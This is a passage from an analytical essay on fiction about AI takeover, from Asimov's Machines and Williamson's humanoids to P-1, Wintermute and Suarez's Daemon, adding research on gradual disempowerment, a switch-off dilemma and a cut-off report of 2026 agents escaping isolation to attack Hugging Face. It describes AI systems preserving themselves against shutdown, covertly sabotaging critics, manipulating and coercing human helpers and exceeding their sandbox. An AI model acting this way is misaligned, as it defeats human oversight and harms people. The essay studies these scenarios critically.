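Williamson's readers already knew about robots designed to be safe. Asimov had set out his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey people unless this conflicts with the First Law. It must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* says Asimov blamed fear of robots on ignorance and superstition, backed by the self-interest of the rich and powerful. Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* discusses "With Folded Hands" as an example of how science fiction writers comment on one another's stories. The Prime Directive is close to the First Law with its clause about inaction taken seriously, since a robot that may not let anyone come to harm has no obvious point at which to stop helping.

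Three years later Asimov published a story in which his own machines rule. He may have been replying to Williamson, or just working out the consequences of the First Law.

"The Evitable Conflict" takes place in 2052. Each of the world's four Regions has a computer, called a Machine, that works out what everybody should produce. War and unemployment have ended. The Machines only give advice, but executives follow it because their own judgement is worse. Nobody can check the calculations, because engineers used each artificial brain to design a better one, about ten times over. Then small problems appear: the steel industry has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is falling short and a food plant at Tientsin in China has laid off workers. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, asks the Machines why, and they reply that the matter admits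 of no explanation.

Byerley suspects that the Society for Humanity, a small group of influential people who oppose the Machines, is ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit it. He plans to outlaw the Society and bar its members from responsible jobs. Susan Calvin, an expert on the minds of robots, tells him not to bother. The Machines know that some executives disobey, and they allow for it in their next calculation, so disobedience cannot explain the errors. She concludes that the Machines made the errors deliberately. Each error harms someone connected with the Society. The engineer on the canal is no longer in charge of it, and the man who ran the food plant has had to find other work.

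Calvin traces this to the First Law, which for a Machine that manages an economy has to protect humanity as a whole. Destroying the Machines would harm humanity, because they keep it from war and hunger, so they must preserve themselves. The Society would destroy them if it could, so they remove its influence while doing its members as little harm as possible. They can't admit this, because people would be hurt to learn that they are no longer in charge, and the First Law forbids hurting them.

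Asimov attacks the starting assumption that humanity was in charge until the Machines arrived, but he doesn't seem to want the reader to reject any of these steps. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, the fortunes of war, and economic and social forces it didn't understand. Byerley finds the prospect horrible, but Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful, because from now on people can avoid every conflict.

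Calvin may be right about the errors, but her explanation gives her no way to find out if she is wrong, a weakness that neither she nor Byerley mentions. She treats four apparent mistakes as evidence that the Machines are working perfectly. If they had made forty, or had ruined someone outside the Society, she could have said that they had reasons too deep for her to see. A faulty Machine, or one with aims of its own, might behave in much the same way and give the same answer to Byerley's question.

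### If people are safe and well supplied, what have they lost?

The case for Asimov's Machines is stronger than a modern reader may expect. He wrote in 1950, after two world wars, a depression and the atomic bomb, and most of the people who suffered in them had no say. A farmer ruined by falling prices is no freer because nobody intended it. He never controlled the economy, so he loses no control to the Machines, and they give him work and peace. Unlike Williamson's humanoids, the Machines don't confiscate footballs or operate on anyone's brain, and their opponents lose a job at worst. The human alternative in the story is Byerley's plan to ban a political group and make applicants for skilled jobs swear that they don't belong to it. Many democracies already let a central bank set interest rates without asking the voters, and few people feel less free because of it.

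A parliament can change the law that governs a central bank, but the people who would propose a similar change to the Machines keep losing their jobs. Calvin accepts this because she is sure the Machines are right. If the Machines were wrong about what is good for humanity, they would use the same method to remove anyone who pointed this out, and everyone else would keep following their advice.

Williamson's case rests partly on boredom. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because she can never play as well as a humanoid. That is believable in a child, but it doesn't prove much about people in general, since computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s and people still play chess. Aurora is a better example, because the humanoids took away her needles instead of letting her decide whether to keep sewing.

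The surgery is the better argument because it removes the humanoids' means of noticing their mistakes. A doctor learns from a patient's complaints that a treatment isn't working, but the humanoids respond to complaints by removing the ability to complain. After the operation, Sledge's attacker really is happy, so by their measure the humanoids have succeeded. But contentment is no longer evidence that the humanoids treat people well, and Underhill misleads them further by pretending to be contented because he is afraid of the operation.

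In a 1991 interview Williamson connected the story with the atomic bomb and with his early childhood on an isolated ranch in the mountains of Mexico. His mother was terrified of the place and kept him in a crib too long. He felt overprotected by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. A child in a crib is safe and well fed, and his parents may be right about the dangers outside, but the arrangement makes sense only because he will grow out of it, whereas the humanoids intend to look after adults this way for ever.

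Williamson and Asimov disagree about facts as well as values. Asimov assumes that the machines would understand what people need, while Williamson assumes they wouldn't understand why a grown woman would want a needle. Almost anyone would prefer Asimov's machines, but the people in the stories can't choose between them. Like the people under Colossus, they can no longer correct their ruler, which is a loss even if the ruler turns out to be benevolent.

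### Alfvén's computers inherit the work

Sledge wrote the Prime Directive, and Asimov's engineers built the First Law into their Machines, so both stories contain an instruction that somebody could have written better. Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1970, included no such instruction in *The Tale of the Big Computer*, which he published in 1966 under the name Olof Johannesson. Its narrator, apparently a computer, looks back from the distant future on how computers came to succeed human beings.

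Nobody in this history decides that computers should rule. Computers take on office work, then teaching, medicine and administration, each time for the sound reason that they are quicker, cheaper or fairer. Social scientists eventually prove that organising a society is too complicated for human brains, and people hand over government as well. Then the system breaks down, and a large part of humanity dies because it can no longer feed or supply itself without computers. The survivors rebuild the computers, this time designing them to manage without human help. By the end, the narrator is considering whether people are still worth keeping.

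The breakdown resembles the one in Forster's story, although his Machine stays broken. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe.

Alfvén's book is a satire, and its officials are conveniently blind, but it is hard to say which of them should have acted differently. A hospital that refused an accurate diagnostic computer would have let patients die without preventing the wider danger. The rent office described earlier was in the same position. Alfvén's society is made up of thousands of such offices, and none is responsible for asking what will happen if they all adopt computers.

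### The argument about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something like this could really happen. They think people could permanently lose their influence without any machine seeking power, and without the sudden leap in ability or coordinated betrayal found in most accounts of AI takeover.

They first ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another, which they think most of us overlook, is that these institutions need people to do the work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their labour. States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers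 and officials, so even a harsh government has some reason to educate them and keep them fairly content.

If AI systems can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, the second kind of influence disappears and the first becomes weaker. A company that has people check every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Workers stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so fewer people could do the work if anybody wanted them back. A strike achieves little when the employer has a substitute. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay it almost nothing. Money also buys political influence and shapes public opinion, so losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others.

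Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people remain rich, perhaps through a basic income, but most economic activity has nothing to do with them and they cannot redirect it. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to buy necessities. Giving each machine better instructions would not be enough to prevent this, since every machine could be doing what its owner asked. In that respect the argument is closer to Alfvén than to Williamson. It also fits the definition of takeover used here only loosely, because power may end up divided among many competing systems.

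An obvious objection is that people would notice. Unlike the residents of Two Rivers, who had a few days, they would have years to see wages fall and vote for someone who promised to do something about it. Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that people's means of resistance would be weakening at the same time. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence both the state and the voters. A country or company that held out would fall behind its competitors.

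The reply explains why resistance would be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Governments have banned profitable things before, including child labour, against the wishes of the industries that relied on them. A state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can also keep serving them. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil, and several other oil states have treated their people much worse. The example suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of one reason to serve the public. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if they lost nearly all the reasons at once, because Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

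*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume, openly or not, that AI will progress without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could be wrong, because mass unemployment might cause enough political trouble to interrupt the progress, but only if this happened while governments still depended on the people causing the trouble.

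*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* presents one version of the scenario as a flowchart, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford the basics. It suggests that much of the remedy would have to come afterwards, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. That would help against hunger but would not restore anyone's influence, just as the humanoids meet all of Aurora's physical needs without restoring hers.

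In their chapters on the economy and culture, Kulveit and colleagues cite economists, students of cultural evolution and AI researchers, but no fiction. They compare people in the worst outcome to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Butler's letter makes a similar comparison, but they could have arrived at it independently, since anyone who wonders what it is like to depend on a more capable species is likely to think of farm animals.

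## Programs that spread through networks and recruit people

Fleming can stop the computer at Thorness with an axe because it stands in one room. The builders of Colossus put theirs under a mountain to prevent such an attack. Even Williamson's humanoids, which are in every house in town, have a single brain on Wing IV that Sledge can target. Once engineers began connecting computers by telephone line, writers could imagine an intelligence spread across many machines, so that smashing one would destroy only one copy or part of it.

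A program spread over thousands of computers is hard to switch off, but it has no body or legal status, so it can't carry a parcel, sign a lease or open a door that isn't electronically controlled. It needs people to do these things, and much of what makes the later stories interesting is how the program finds them and what it gives them in return.

### The telephone network and P-1

In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", which *Playboy* printed in the mid-1960s, engineers have linked the world's telephone exchanges by satellite, and one night every telephone rings at once because the network has become conscious. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes the reporter John Markoff, who describes the network as acting like a newborn baby and causing chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. The engineers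 think of disconnecting the satellites too late to stop it.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places Clarke's story among those in which a mind emerges from any sufficiently complex system for handling data. His characters compare the number of switches in the network with the number of nerve cells in a brain. This is a weak reason to expect a mind, since the same number of unconnected switches would compare equally well. The network also takes over equipment without needing anyone's cooperation. History of Information reports that Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has credited the story as an inspiration.

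In 1971 Bob Thomas of the American company BBN wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, and a second program, Reaper, to remove it. Self-copying programs soon appeared in novels, including John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) and Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which the program has a mind.

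Ryan's hero, Gregory Burgess, is a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada. He writes a program that breaks into other computers over telephone links, copies itself and learns from its failures. The university expels him. He improves the program on rented computer time, and when it stops answering he assumes that his command to shut it down has worked. Three years later it contacts him at his job. It now occupies 20,000 large computers, nearly all of those in the United States, and speaks fluent English. It explains that he had told it to look for more memory and to avoid detection, and that these aims were close enough to hunger and fear to start it thinking.

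Spreading makes P-1 harder to remove. Suppose the owners of all 20,000 computers try to remove it, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of success. About 20 copies would survive on average, and the chance that none would is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or roughly one in 500 million. A single survivor could then spread again. This calculation assumes that each owner succeeds or fails independently, but copies of one program share its weaknesses, so a method that removed P-1 from one computer would probably work on most of the others, if the owners could agree to use it at the same time.

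P-1 then partly gives up this advantage. It worries about power failures and people, so it wants to move into Pi-Delta, a heavily guarded government computer that can keep running without outside supplies. It also wants a new type of memory, large enough to hold all of it at once. It needs human help for both and could not sign the contracts itself, so it arranges grant money for Gregory. He and his wife Linda found a company and bring in Dr Hundley, the memory's original developer.

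Other people serve P-1 without knowing it. When Burke, a naval investigator, becomes a danger, P-1 alters what a flight controller sees on his screen. The controller gives the wrong instructions, and Burke's plane crashes. The controller is in the same position as the operators of SAGE, who saw only the computer's interpretation of the radar.

Once P-1 is inside Pi-Delta, the army has a building to attack. Gregory dies trying to protect the machine, and P-1, which had agreed to let the soldiers in to save lives, blows up the building. Months later, Linda types P-1's name at a terminal in Waterloo and gets a reply in Pig Latin. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ryan, Thomas J* remarks that P-1 is fortunately moving towards adulthood, as the title implies.

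### Neuromancer: an AI hires a gang

William Gibson knew little about how computers worked when he wrote *Neuromancer* (1984). Its central AI, Wintermute, achieves its aims mainly by managing people. The Tessier-Ashpools, a rich and reclusive family, planned Wintermute and another AI, Neuromancer, as two halves of a single greater mind, but the law forbids them to join. An agency called the Turing Registry polices AIs, and one character compares its power over them to a shotgun wired to each machine's forehead.

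Wintermute has a built-in need to merge with its other half, but first somebody has to speak a password at a terminal in the family's home, a villa on a space station. Its makers deliberately made the merger depend on a human by designing Wintermute so that it can never know the password. Wintermute therefore assembles a gang of criminals to get hold of someone who knows it.

Wintermute first needs a manager who can rent rooms, pay wages and meet people face to face. It finds Willis Corto, an army officer who had a mental breakdown after learning that his government had sent his unit on a mission it knew would probably fail. Wintermute builds a new personality, called Armitage, over what remains of Corto's. Armitage recruits Case, a hacker who can no longer work because a former employer damaged his nervous system. Armitage pays for surgery to repair the damage, but has the surgeons leave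 a slow-acting poison in Case's body that will cripple him again unless he finishes the job. Molly, a mercenary, works for money. A colony of Rastafarians in orbit provides transport because its elders hear Wintermute's voice on the radio and take it for prophecy. The novelist Samuel R. Delany called the book extraordinary but objected to how easily Gibson lets the AI manipulate the Rastafarians.

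These arrangements are fragile. Armitage turns back into Corto at a critical moment, and Wintermute kills him. Peter Riviera, an illusionist in the gang, changes sides. The password comes from 3Jane, the only member of the family who is awake, after Case and Molly win her over and press her to say it. Wintermute is far more intelligent than anyone it employs, but it succeeds through ordinary criminal methods and depends on Case and Molly to improvise.

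The Turing agents recognise the danger posed by an AI's human helpers. They arrest Case for conspiring to enlarge an AI's powers, but Wintermute kills them with automatic machinery. Punishing the helpers would have been a poor defence anyway, because Case has more to fear from the poison than from a court, and for much of the story he doesn't know who he is working for.

The merged mind spreads through all the world's networks. When Case asks whether it runs the world now, it tells him that things aren't different. It has found a signal from Alpha Centauri and, like Hoyle's Cloud, seems to care more about meeting its own kind than about governing people. It doesn't take over, but only because it doesn't want to. A handful of people have removed the one legal check on it in return for wages and an antidote, without asking what it would do next.

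### A Fire Upon the Deep: the price of pulling the plug

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote a well-known essay on the singularity (1993). His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is set in a galaxy where the laws of physics limit intelligence more strongly toward the centre. Near the centre, even human intelligence is impossible. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, which supports human thought but not thinking machines. Farther out, AI and faster-than-light travel both work, and superintelligences called Powers live beyond that region.

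Researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation, find an ancient archive at the edge of the Powers' region. While exploring it they wake a superintelligence, later known as the Blight, which gradually gains control of their laboratory. They are in much the same position as the scientists at Thorness, except that they travelled to the dangerous information instead of receiving it by radio. They notice the takeover too late and flee in two ships. The Blight destroys the one carrying most of the adults. The other escapes with many of the laboratory's children and a hidden means of stopping the Blight.

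In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the Blight takes over Straumli Realm and sends propaganda across the Net, an interstellar system of discussion groups modelled on Usenet. Relay, a company that carries this traffic, stands to profit from interest in the Blight until the Blight destroys it. More civilisations then fall. The Blight needs researchers to start it, and afterwards it needs bodies, ships and more archives, but it doesn't have to pay people because it can reshape the minds of whole populations. Since people have no choice after the researchers' first mistake, the novel is less useful than *Neuromancer* for understanding why people might cooperate with a machine.

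Vinge is better at showing how the threat of control destroys trust, which helps the Blight whether or not the people under suspicion work for it. The Skroderiders are plantlike traders who rely on wheeled machines for short-term memory, and the Blight can take control of any of them through those machines. Two Skroderiders, Blueshell and Greenstalk, own the ship that goes to rescue the children. They have done nothing wrong, but after their crewmates learn of the weakness, nobody can be sure of them. Blueshell eventually dies saving one of the children. Meanwhile, a rumour spreads on the Net that the Blight spreads through humans, and fanatics who believe it destroy Sjandra Kei, the largest human civilisation in the region.

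One of the most successful manipulators in the book is Steel, who is not a superintelligence but a warlord among the doglike inhabitants of a medieval planet. He holds a boy called Jefri, whose parents Steel's side killed, and convinces him that a neighbouring kingdom was responsible. Jefri talks by radio to Ravna, a human on the rescue ship, and persuades her to help Steel build cannons. Ravna has a starship and knows far more than Steel does, but her only account of what is happening comes from a frightened child.

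In Vinge's novel, the weapon from the laboratory stops the Blight by pushing the Slow Zone outwards for thousands of light years, so that no machine in the region can think. Thousands of civilisations lose the technology that keeps them alive, and trillions die. Removing P-1 would also mean shutting down machines that people depend on, though on a smaller scale. To be certain of removing it, Americans in 1977 would have had to shut down nearly every large computer in the country at the same time, including those that ran the banks and air traffic control. An intelligence that lives in a network everybody needs has leverage over them, even if it never makes a threat.

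### Daemon: tasks, rewards and threats from a dead man

Daniel Suarez designed database systems for companies. In Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, he explained how he came to write his first novel, *Daemon*, which he self-published in 2006. While working on an algorithm that "tells a thousand people what to do", he would realise how much somebody could achieve with a few well-placed programs before anyone noticed. In the novel, Matthew Sobol, a computer game designer dying of brain cancer, leaves behind programs that watch the news for his obituary and start to act when it appears.

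The Daemon, as these programs are called, has no mind. The book blogger Warwick quotes a passage from the novel that describes it as "a collection of specific rules searching for recognizable patterns". Suarez explained the method to the German journalist Frank Rieger in an interview reprinted on P2P Foundation's *Daemon*. The Daemon begins with three goals: to infect corporate networks, to find human followers with the help of consumer data and social networks, and to manage what the followers do. It manages them by repeating four steps:

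1. It gives somebody a task.
2. It offers a reward for doing the task or threatens a punishment for refusing.
3. It scans public news reports for signs that the task is complete.
4. When it finds them, it starts whatever task comes next.

To kill a banker, for example, the Daemon needs only a name, a payment and a rule for recognising a headline about the death. It can do this without any concept of banks or death.

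Different recruits want different things, and Sobol has prepared for many of them:

| Person | What the Daemon gets | How it pays or compels them |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Gragg, an identity thief | A commander for violent attacks | High rank and power, after a deadly test hidden in a game |
| Charles Mosely, a convicted killer | An executioner | Release from prison, a new identity and a safe home for his son |
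| Anji Anderson, a reporter who has lost her job | Favourable news coverage | A new career built on the stories it gives her |
| Company executives | Money, computers and legal cover | A threat to erase their data |
| Disgruntled employees | Help from inside those companies | A chance to act on grievances over job and benefit cuts |
| Peter Sebeck, a detective | A scapegoat, and later a messenger | It frames him, then secretly saves him from execution |

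The executives matter most, because they already have bank accounts, premises and lawyers. In a video recorded before his death, Sobol tells them that the Daemon now runs their computer systems and that business will continue as before, perhaps better. If they contact the authorities, the Daemon will erase the company's data. If they keep quiet, they can take customers from the companies that resisted. The executives keep their titles and offices but can no longer refuse an order, which is capture in the sense used here.

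An executive in this position can obey the Daemon, which costs the company an amount *c*, or report it. Reporting costs nothing if the authorities can stop the Daemon, but it costs the company's entire value, *V*, if they can't. If the authorities' chance of success is *s*, reporting is the better choice only when (1 − *s*) × *V* is less than *c*. If obeying costs a tenth of the company's value, the executive needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that the authorities will succeed. Thousands of companies acting together would have a better chance, because the Daemon could hardly erase all of them without ruining the economy that supports it. But they would first have to contact one another, and the Daemon monitors for such contact.

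The threat is also unusually believable. Natalie Philips, who leads the National Security Agency's investigation, says the Daemon answers to no one and cannot be deterred by punishment. Nobody can arrest Sobol or bargain with him, because he is dead. Human criminals have since carried out part of this threat. In 2021 the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line in the eastern United States, paid about $4.4 million to criminals who had locked its computers. Unlike Sobol, these criminals were alive, and investigators later recovered some of the money.

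In the novel, the Daemon frames Sebeck, which leads the press and public to dismiss the whole affair as a hoax. Officials discover that Sebeck is innocent and the Daemon is real, but they go ahead with his execution to keep the hoax story alive and protect the infected companies. The Daemon does not have to recruit them, because it has put them in a position where telling the truth would do more damage than killing an innocent man.

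### Does capture need intelligence?

P-1, Wintermute and the Blight all have minds, and two of them are far more intelligent than people. If Suarez is right, a program with no mind or understanding could take control of an institution, provided it had control of enough money and information and people followed its instructions.

In a talk at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, Suarez also applied the idea to ordinary software, claiming that a takeover is already under way by "bots" that set credit scores and connect telephone calls (summarised in Saffo, 2008, *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon"*). Suarez (2008), in *Daemon*, compared bots to parasites, which can be dangerous without being clever. Stray, in *Weak AI Will Win*, drew the lesson that people can lose control well before anything on the internet becomes conscious. Calling this a takeover goes too far, because a legislature can still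 change the rules for credit scores. It is closer to the rent office, where a program makes the decisions because checking them takes too long.

It is easy to accept that the novel's Daemon needs no consciousness, because the executives would make the same calculation if the threat came from a machine that feels nothing. It is more doubtful that the Daemon needs no superior intelligence, because Sobol had plenty. He predicted how detectives, bankers and murderers would behave months after his death, and wrote rules for all of it. Rieger suggested to Suarez that Sobol would have needed supernatural powers to write and test so much software. Suarez answered that Sobol had used many programmers who did not know what their work was for, and that the recruits later improved the system themselves. That explains how the Daemon could grow once it had followers, but not how it survived its first weeks,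 when it depended entirely on Sobol's guesses.

Suarez also admitted that he wrote scenes in which the Daemon failed or left a follower stuck in a hopeless loop. He thought they were accurate but cut them because they slowed the story. The cut scenes are probably the best evidence of how such a program would really behave. A system that checks its results by reading the news, for instance, should be easy to deceive with a false report. Fleming and Dawnay's attempt to deceive the computer at Thorness fails only because Andromeda finds out. Once the Daemon has enough recruits, it too has people who can discover a deception. Suarez told Rieger that they serve as its eyes and ears and have a stake in its survival.

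The Daemon relies on people's understanding. Sobol supplied some in advance and the recruits supply the rest, each seeing a small part of the plan. This makes the Daemon more believable than the Blight and also suggests a way to stop it, since it would struggle if enough people stopped lending it their judgement. Suarez's recruits have little reason to stop, because the Daemon rewards those who improve it and kills those who try to wreck it.

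In the sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), millions of ordinary people join the Daemon's private network, the Darknet. They rate one another publicly and build self-sufficient farming towns in places like Greeley, Iowa. A recorded version of Sobol argues that without the takeover, global capitalism would have collapsed and billions would have died. Colossus defends its rule with much the same argument, and outsiders are no better able to check it than Sobol's. Suarez told Time that he wanted readers to first see the Daemon as a villain and then wonder whether others were worse.

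He also told Time that he opposes any power that doesn't have to answer to society, and that efficiency undermines democracy because a more efficient system needs fewer people to run it. Kulveit and colleagues later developed a similar argument at length. His Darknet only partly meets his own standard, because only members can vote each other's reputations up or down, and the people its armed motorcycles kill are outsiders. Votes don't always limit a member's power either. Gragg, now calling himself Loki, remains one of the most powerful members although most of the others hate and fear him.

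## What the plots share, and how they compare with AI systems of 2026

Forster's Machine has no plans and Suarez's Daemon has a dead man's, but people keep both running because doing without them would cost too much. Here is how eleven of the main stories compare on the five questions from the beginning:

| Story | How does it get in? | What does it control? | Why do people keep it running? | What does it want? | What stops it? |
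|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Stops* (1909) | People build it for comfort | Air, food, housing, births | They cannot live without it | Probably nothing | It breaks down |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Free trials | Homes, banks, police, courts | It does all the work and cures objectors by surgery | To keep people from harm | Nothing |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Governments use it for planning | The world economy | Its advice is better than theirs | The good of humanity | Nothing |
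| *The Black Cloud* (1957) | It arrives from space | Sunlight | They cannot remove it | Energy and knowledge | It leaves |
| *A for Andromeda* (1961) | A radio message | Weapons design and medicine | Each institution gains something | To replace humanity | An axe |
| *Colossus* (1966) | A government installs it | Two nuclear arsenals | It punishes every attempt to stop it | Peace under its own rule | Martians, in the sequel |
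| *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) | One office at a time | Administration, then government | It is quicker, cheaper and fairer | Nothing at first | A collapse, but survivors rebuild it |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | Telephone links | 20,000 computers | Hardly anyone knows it is there | To survive | An army attack, which misses a copy |
| *Neuromancer* (1984) | A rich family builds it | Money and a gang of criminals | Its owners trust the legal limits on it | To join its other half | Nothing, once the gang removes the limits |
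| *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | Researchers wake it | The minds of whole populations | It reshapes anyone who might object | More power | A weapon that also kills trillions |
| *Daemon* (2006) | It infects company networks | Companies and recruits | It threatens some and rewards others | Its dead designer's goals | Nothing |

In ten of the eleven, people build the intelligence or start it themselves. Only Hoyle's Cloud arrives uninvited.

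The last column is discouraging, but it is weak evidence of how often a real machine would escape control. A novel in which a technician noticed something odd early on and shut the machine down would be very short, so novelists write about the cases where nobody does.

### Six devices that keep the machine running

An author who needs the machine to last for three hundred pages has a limited number of ways to manage it, and the same six keep coming back:

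1. The gift that brings dependence is a real benefit that people come to rely on until they can't afford to lose it. Examples are the interceptor at Thorness and the humanoids' housework.
2. The machine that cannot be switched off has no switch, defends its switch, or has one that nobody dares to use.
3. The single expert whose warning is ignored sees the danger before anyone in power does, as Fleming does.
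4. The rivalry that forbids delay makes stopping look more dangerous than carrying on, because an opponent would carry on.
5. The human agent does what the machine can't do for itself, such as renting a room or speaking a password.
6. The instruction obeyed too literally gives a machine a dangerous aim without any malice. P-1 starts with orders to find more memory and avoid detection.

The gift and the rivalry are the most convincing plot devices because they work on sensible people. The ignored expert is the weakest. Readers know that Fleming is right because he is the hero, but his minister can't know that. If a ministry hears twenty alarming predictions about new technology in a decade and one is correct, an official who ignores any particular warning will usually be right, although ignoring all of them may be a terrible policy if the correct one is about the end of the country. The device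 is more believable when the expert is partly to blame, because his superiors have already heard him argue the opposite. Fleming urged the government to build the computer, Forbin designed Colossus, and Sledge invented the humanoids.

Understanding what its makers meant doesn't oblige a machine to act on it. This answers an old objection to plots about literal instructions, that a machine clever enough to outwit a government would surely understand its makers' intent. It probably would. The humanoids know that Aurora wants her sewing needles back but don't return them, and more intelligence would only help them find any she had hidden.

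### Why neither government switches off

An example with invented numbers illustrates the rivalry. Suppose two hostile governments, A and B, each have a machine that runs their defences, and each government starts with 10 points. If only one machine is on, its owner gains 4 points and the other side loses 4. Both governments also lose 3 points for each machine that is on, because it might get out of control and harm everybody. Each cell gives A's score and then B's.

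| | B switches off | B leaves its machine on |
|---|---|---|
| A switches off | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| A leaves its machine on | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B switches its machine off, A gets 10 points by doing the same and 11 by leaving its own machine on. If B leaves its machine on, A gets 3 points by switching off and 4 by leaving its own on. A's ministers therefore gain one point by leaving their machine on, whatever B does. B's ministers reason the same way, so both governments get 4 points when they could both have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

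Call the advantage *a* and the loss from each running machine *r*. Leaving its machine on always changes a government's own result by *a* − *r*, here 4 − 3 = 1. The trap exists whenever *r* is above zero but below *a*, so making the machines more dangerous doesn't remove it until *r* passes *a*. With *r* at 3.9, both sides end up with 2.2 points and still leave their machines on. With *r* at 5, each side does better by switching off even if the other doesn't, so leaders who feared the machines that much would need no treaty.

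The other solution is to penalize leaving a machine on by more than *a* − *r*. A penalty of 2 points lowers the results of leaving it on from 11 and 4 to 9 and 2, below the 10 and 3 for switching it off. The penalty applies only if somebody detects the machine, so if inspectors would find only one hidden machine in four, it has to exceed 4 points.

Repetition also helps if each side can see what the other is doing. A government that cheats gains 1 point, then loses 6 points in every later round once its rival switches back on. Repetition doesn't help if a single round of cheating gives a permanent lead.

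Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company that makes the Claude models, describes the position of AI companies in roughly this way. It argues that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued while the others paused could take the lead. A pause by one company would mainly change which company was ahead. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

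The argument is sound if the payoffs are like those in the table, but a company that profits from continuing has a motive to believe they are. If its profits with every machine running are worth more to it than its share of the risk, it isn't in a trap, and its rivals are an excuse. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is trapped until somebody offers a pause that the company could verify.

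In *Colossus*, the two governments cooperate to cut the line between the machines. Later, both governments want to shut down both machines, but by then they have no way to do it.

### Where the writers disagree

Williamson's humanoids and Asimov's Machines want to look after people, the computer at Thorness wants to replace them, and Hoyle's Cloud hardly thinks about them until they contact it. These differences affect which precautions would help. Asking who sent the design and why can help against malice, but a well-meant rule with a mistake in it is dangerous even if the sender is good, so the builders need a way to change the rule later.

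Colossus takes power in days, while Forster's Machine does so over generations. People facing a takeover as fast as Colossus's can rely only on precautions they took beforehand. Alfvén's officials have years to act but never face a deadline, and they never act.

In many of these stories, several machines also merge or act as one. Colossus joins Guardian, Wintermute joins Neuromancer, and Asimov's four regional Machines never conflict. This simplifies the dialogue and, even more, the takeover, because nobody can play one machine off against another. Alfvén's computers stay separate and take over without conspiring, which suggests that merging is more a plot choice than a necessity.

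P-1 and Clarke's telephone network are conscious and the Daemon isn't. This makes little difference to the people they threaten, but it would matter a great deal in deciding whether it was wrong to destroy the machine. Ryan takes that question seriously enough to let his hero die for P-1, while most of the other authors don't address it.

### The people behind the machines

Each machine resembles a human power that readers already had reason to distrust. *Colossus* expresses the fear of nuclear war, and of a few leaders who could start one. *The Black Cloud* is about rule by experts, which Hoyle partly favors. Asimov's Machines are also experts, which do the work of economists and are always right. Forster and Alfvén describe bureaucracies in which every office does its duty and none is responsible for the result. In *A for Andromeda*, which is about foreign influence, a declining country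 accepts advanced technology from a power whose purposes it doesn't know. Gibson and Suarez write about corporations, and so do Hoyle and Elliot when a conglomerate buys the enzyme. These are interpretations, and most of the stories would fit more than one of them.

Much of the fear in these plots would remain if people replaced the machines. A foreign government that offered Britain an interceptor in 1961 would have been welcomed much as Andromeda was. Extortionists could send most of the Daemon's threats. A general with sole command of the missiles could rule like Colossus for a time, but he would have to sleep and depend on officers who might arrest him. In most of these plots, the machine is more frightening than a human tyrant because the usual ways of getting rid of one don't work on it.

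Even if the fear of AI takeover began as a fear of generals or bureaucrats, it could still be justified about AI. Whether it is depends on what the machines can do.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Three documented developments of 2026 resemble the stories closely enough to compare with their plot devices. None was a takeover, because people lost no lasting power over any government, army or economy and could still overrule the machines in each case.

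In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for developers. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

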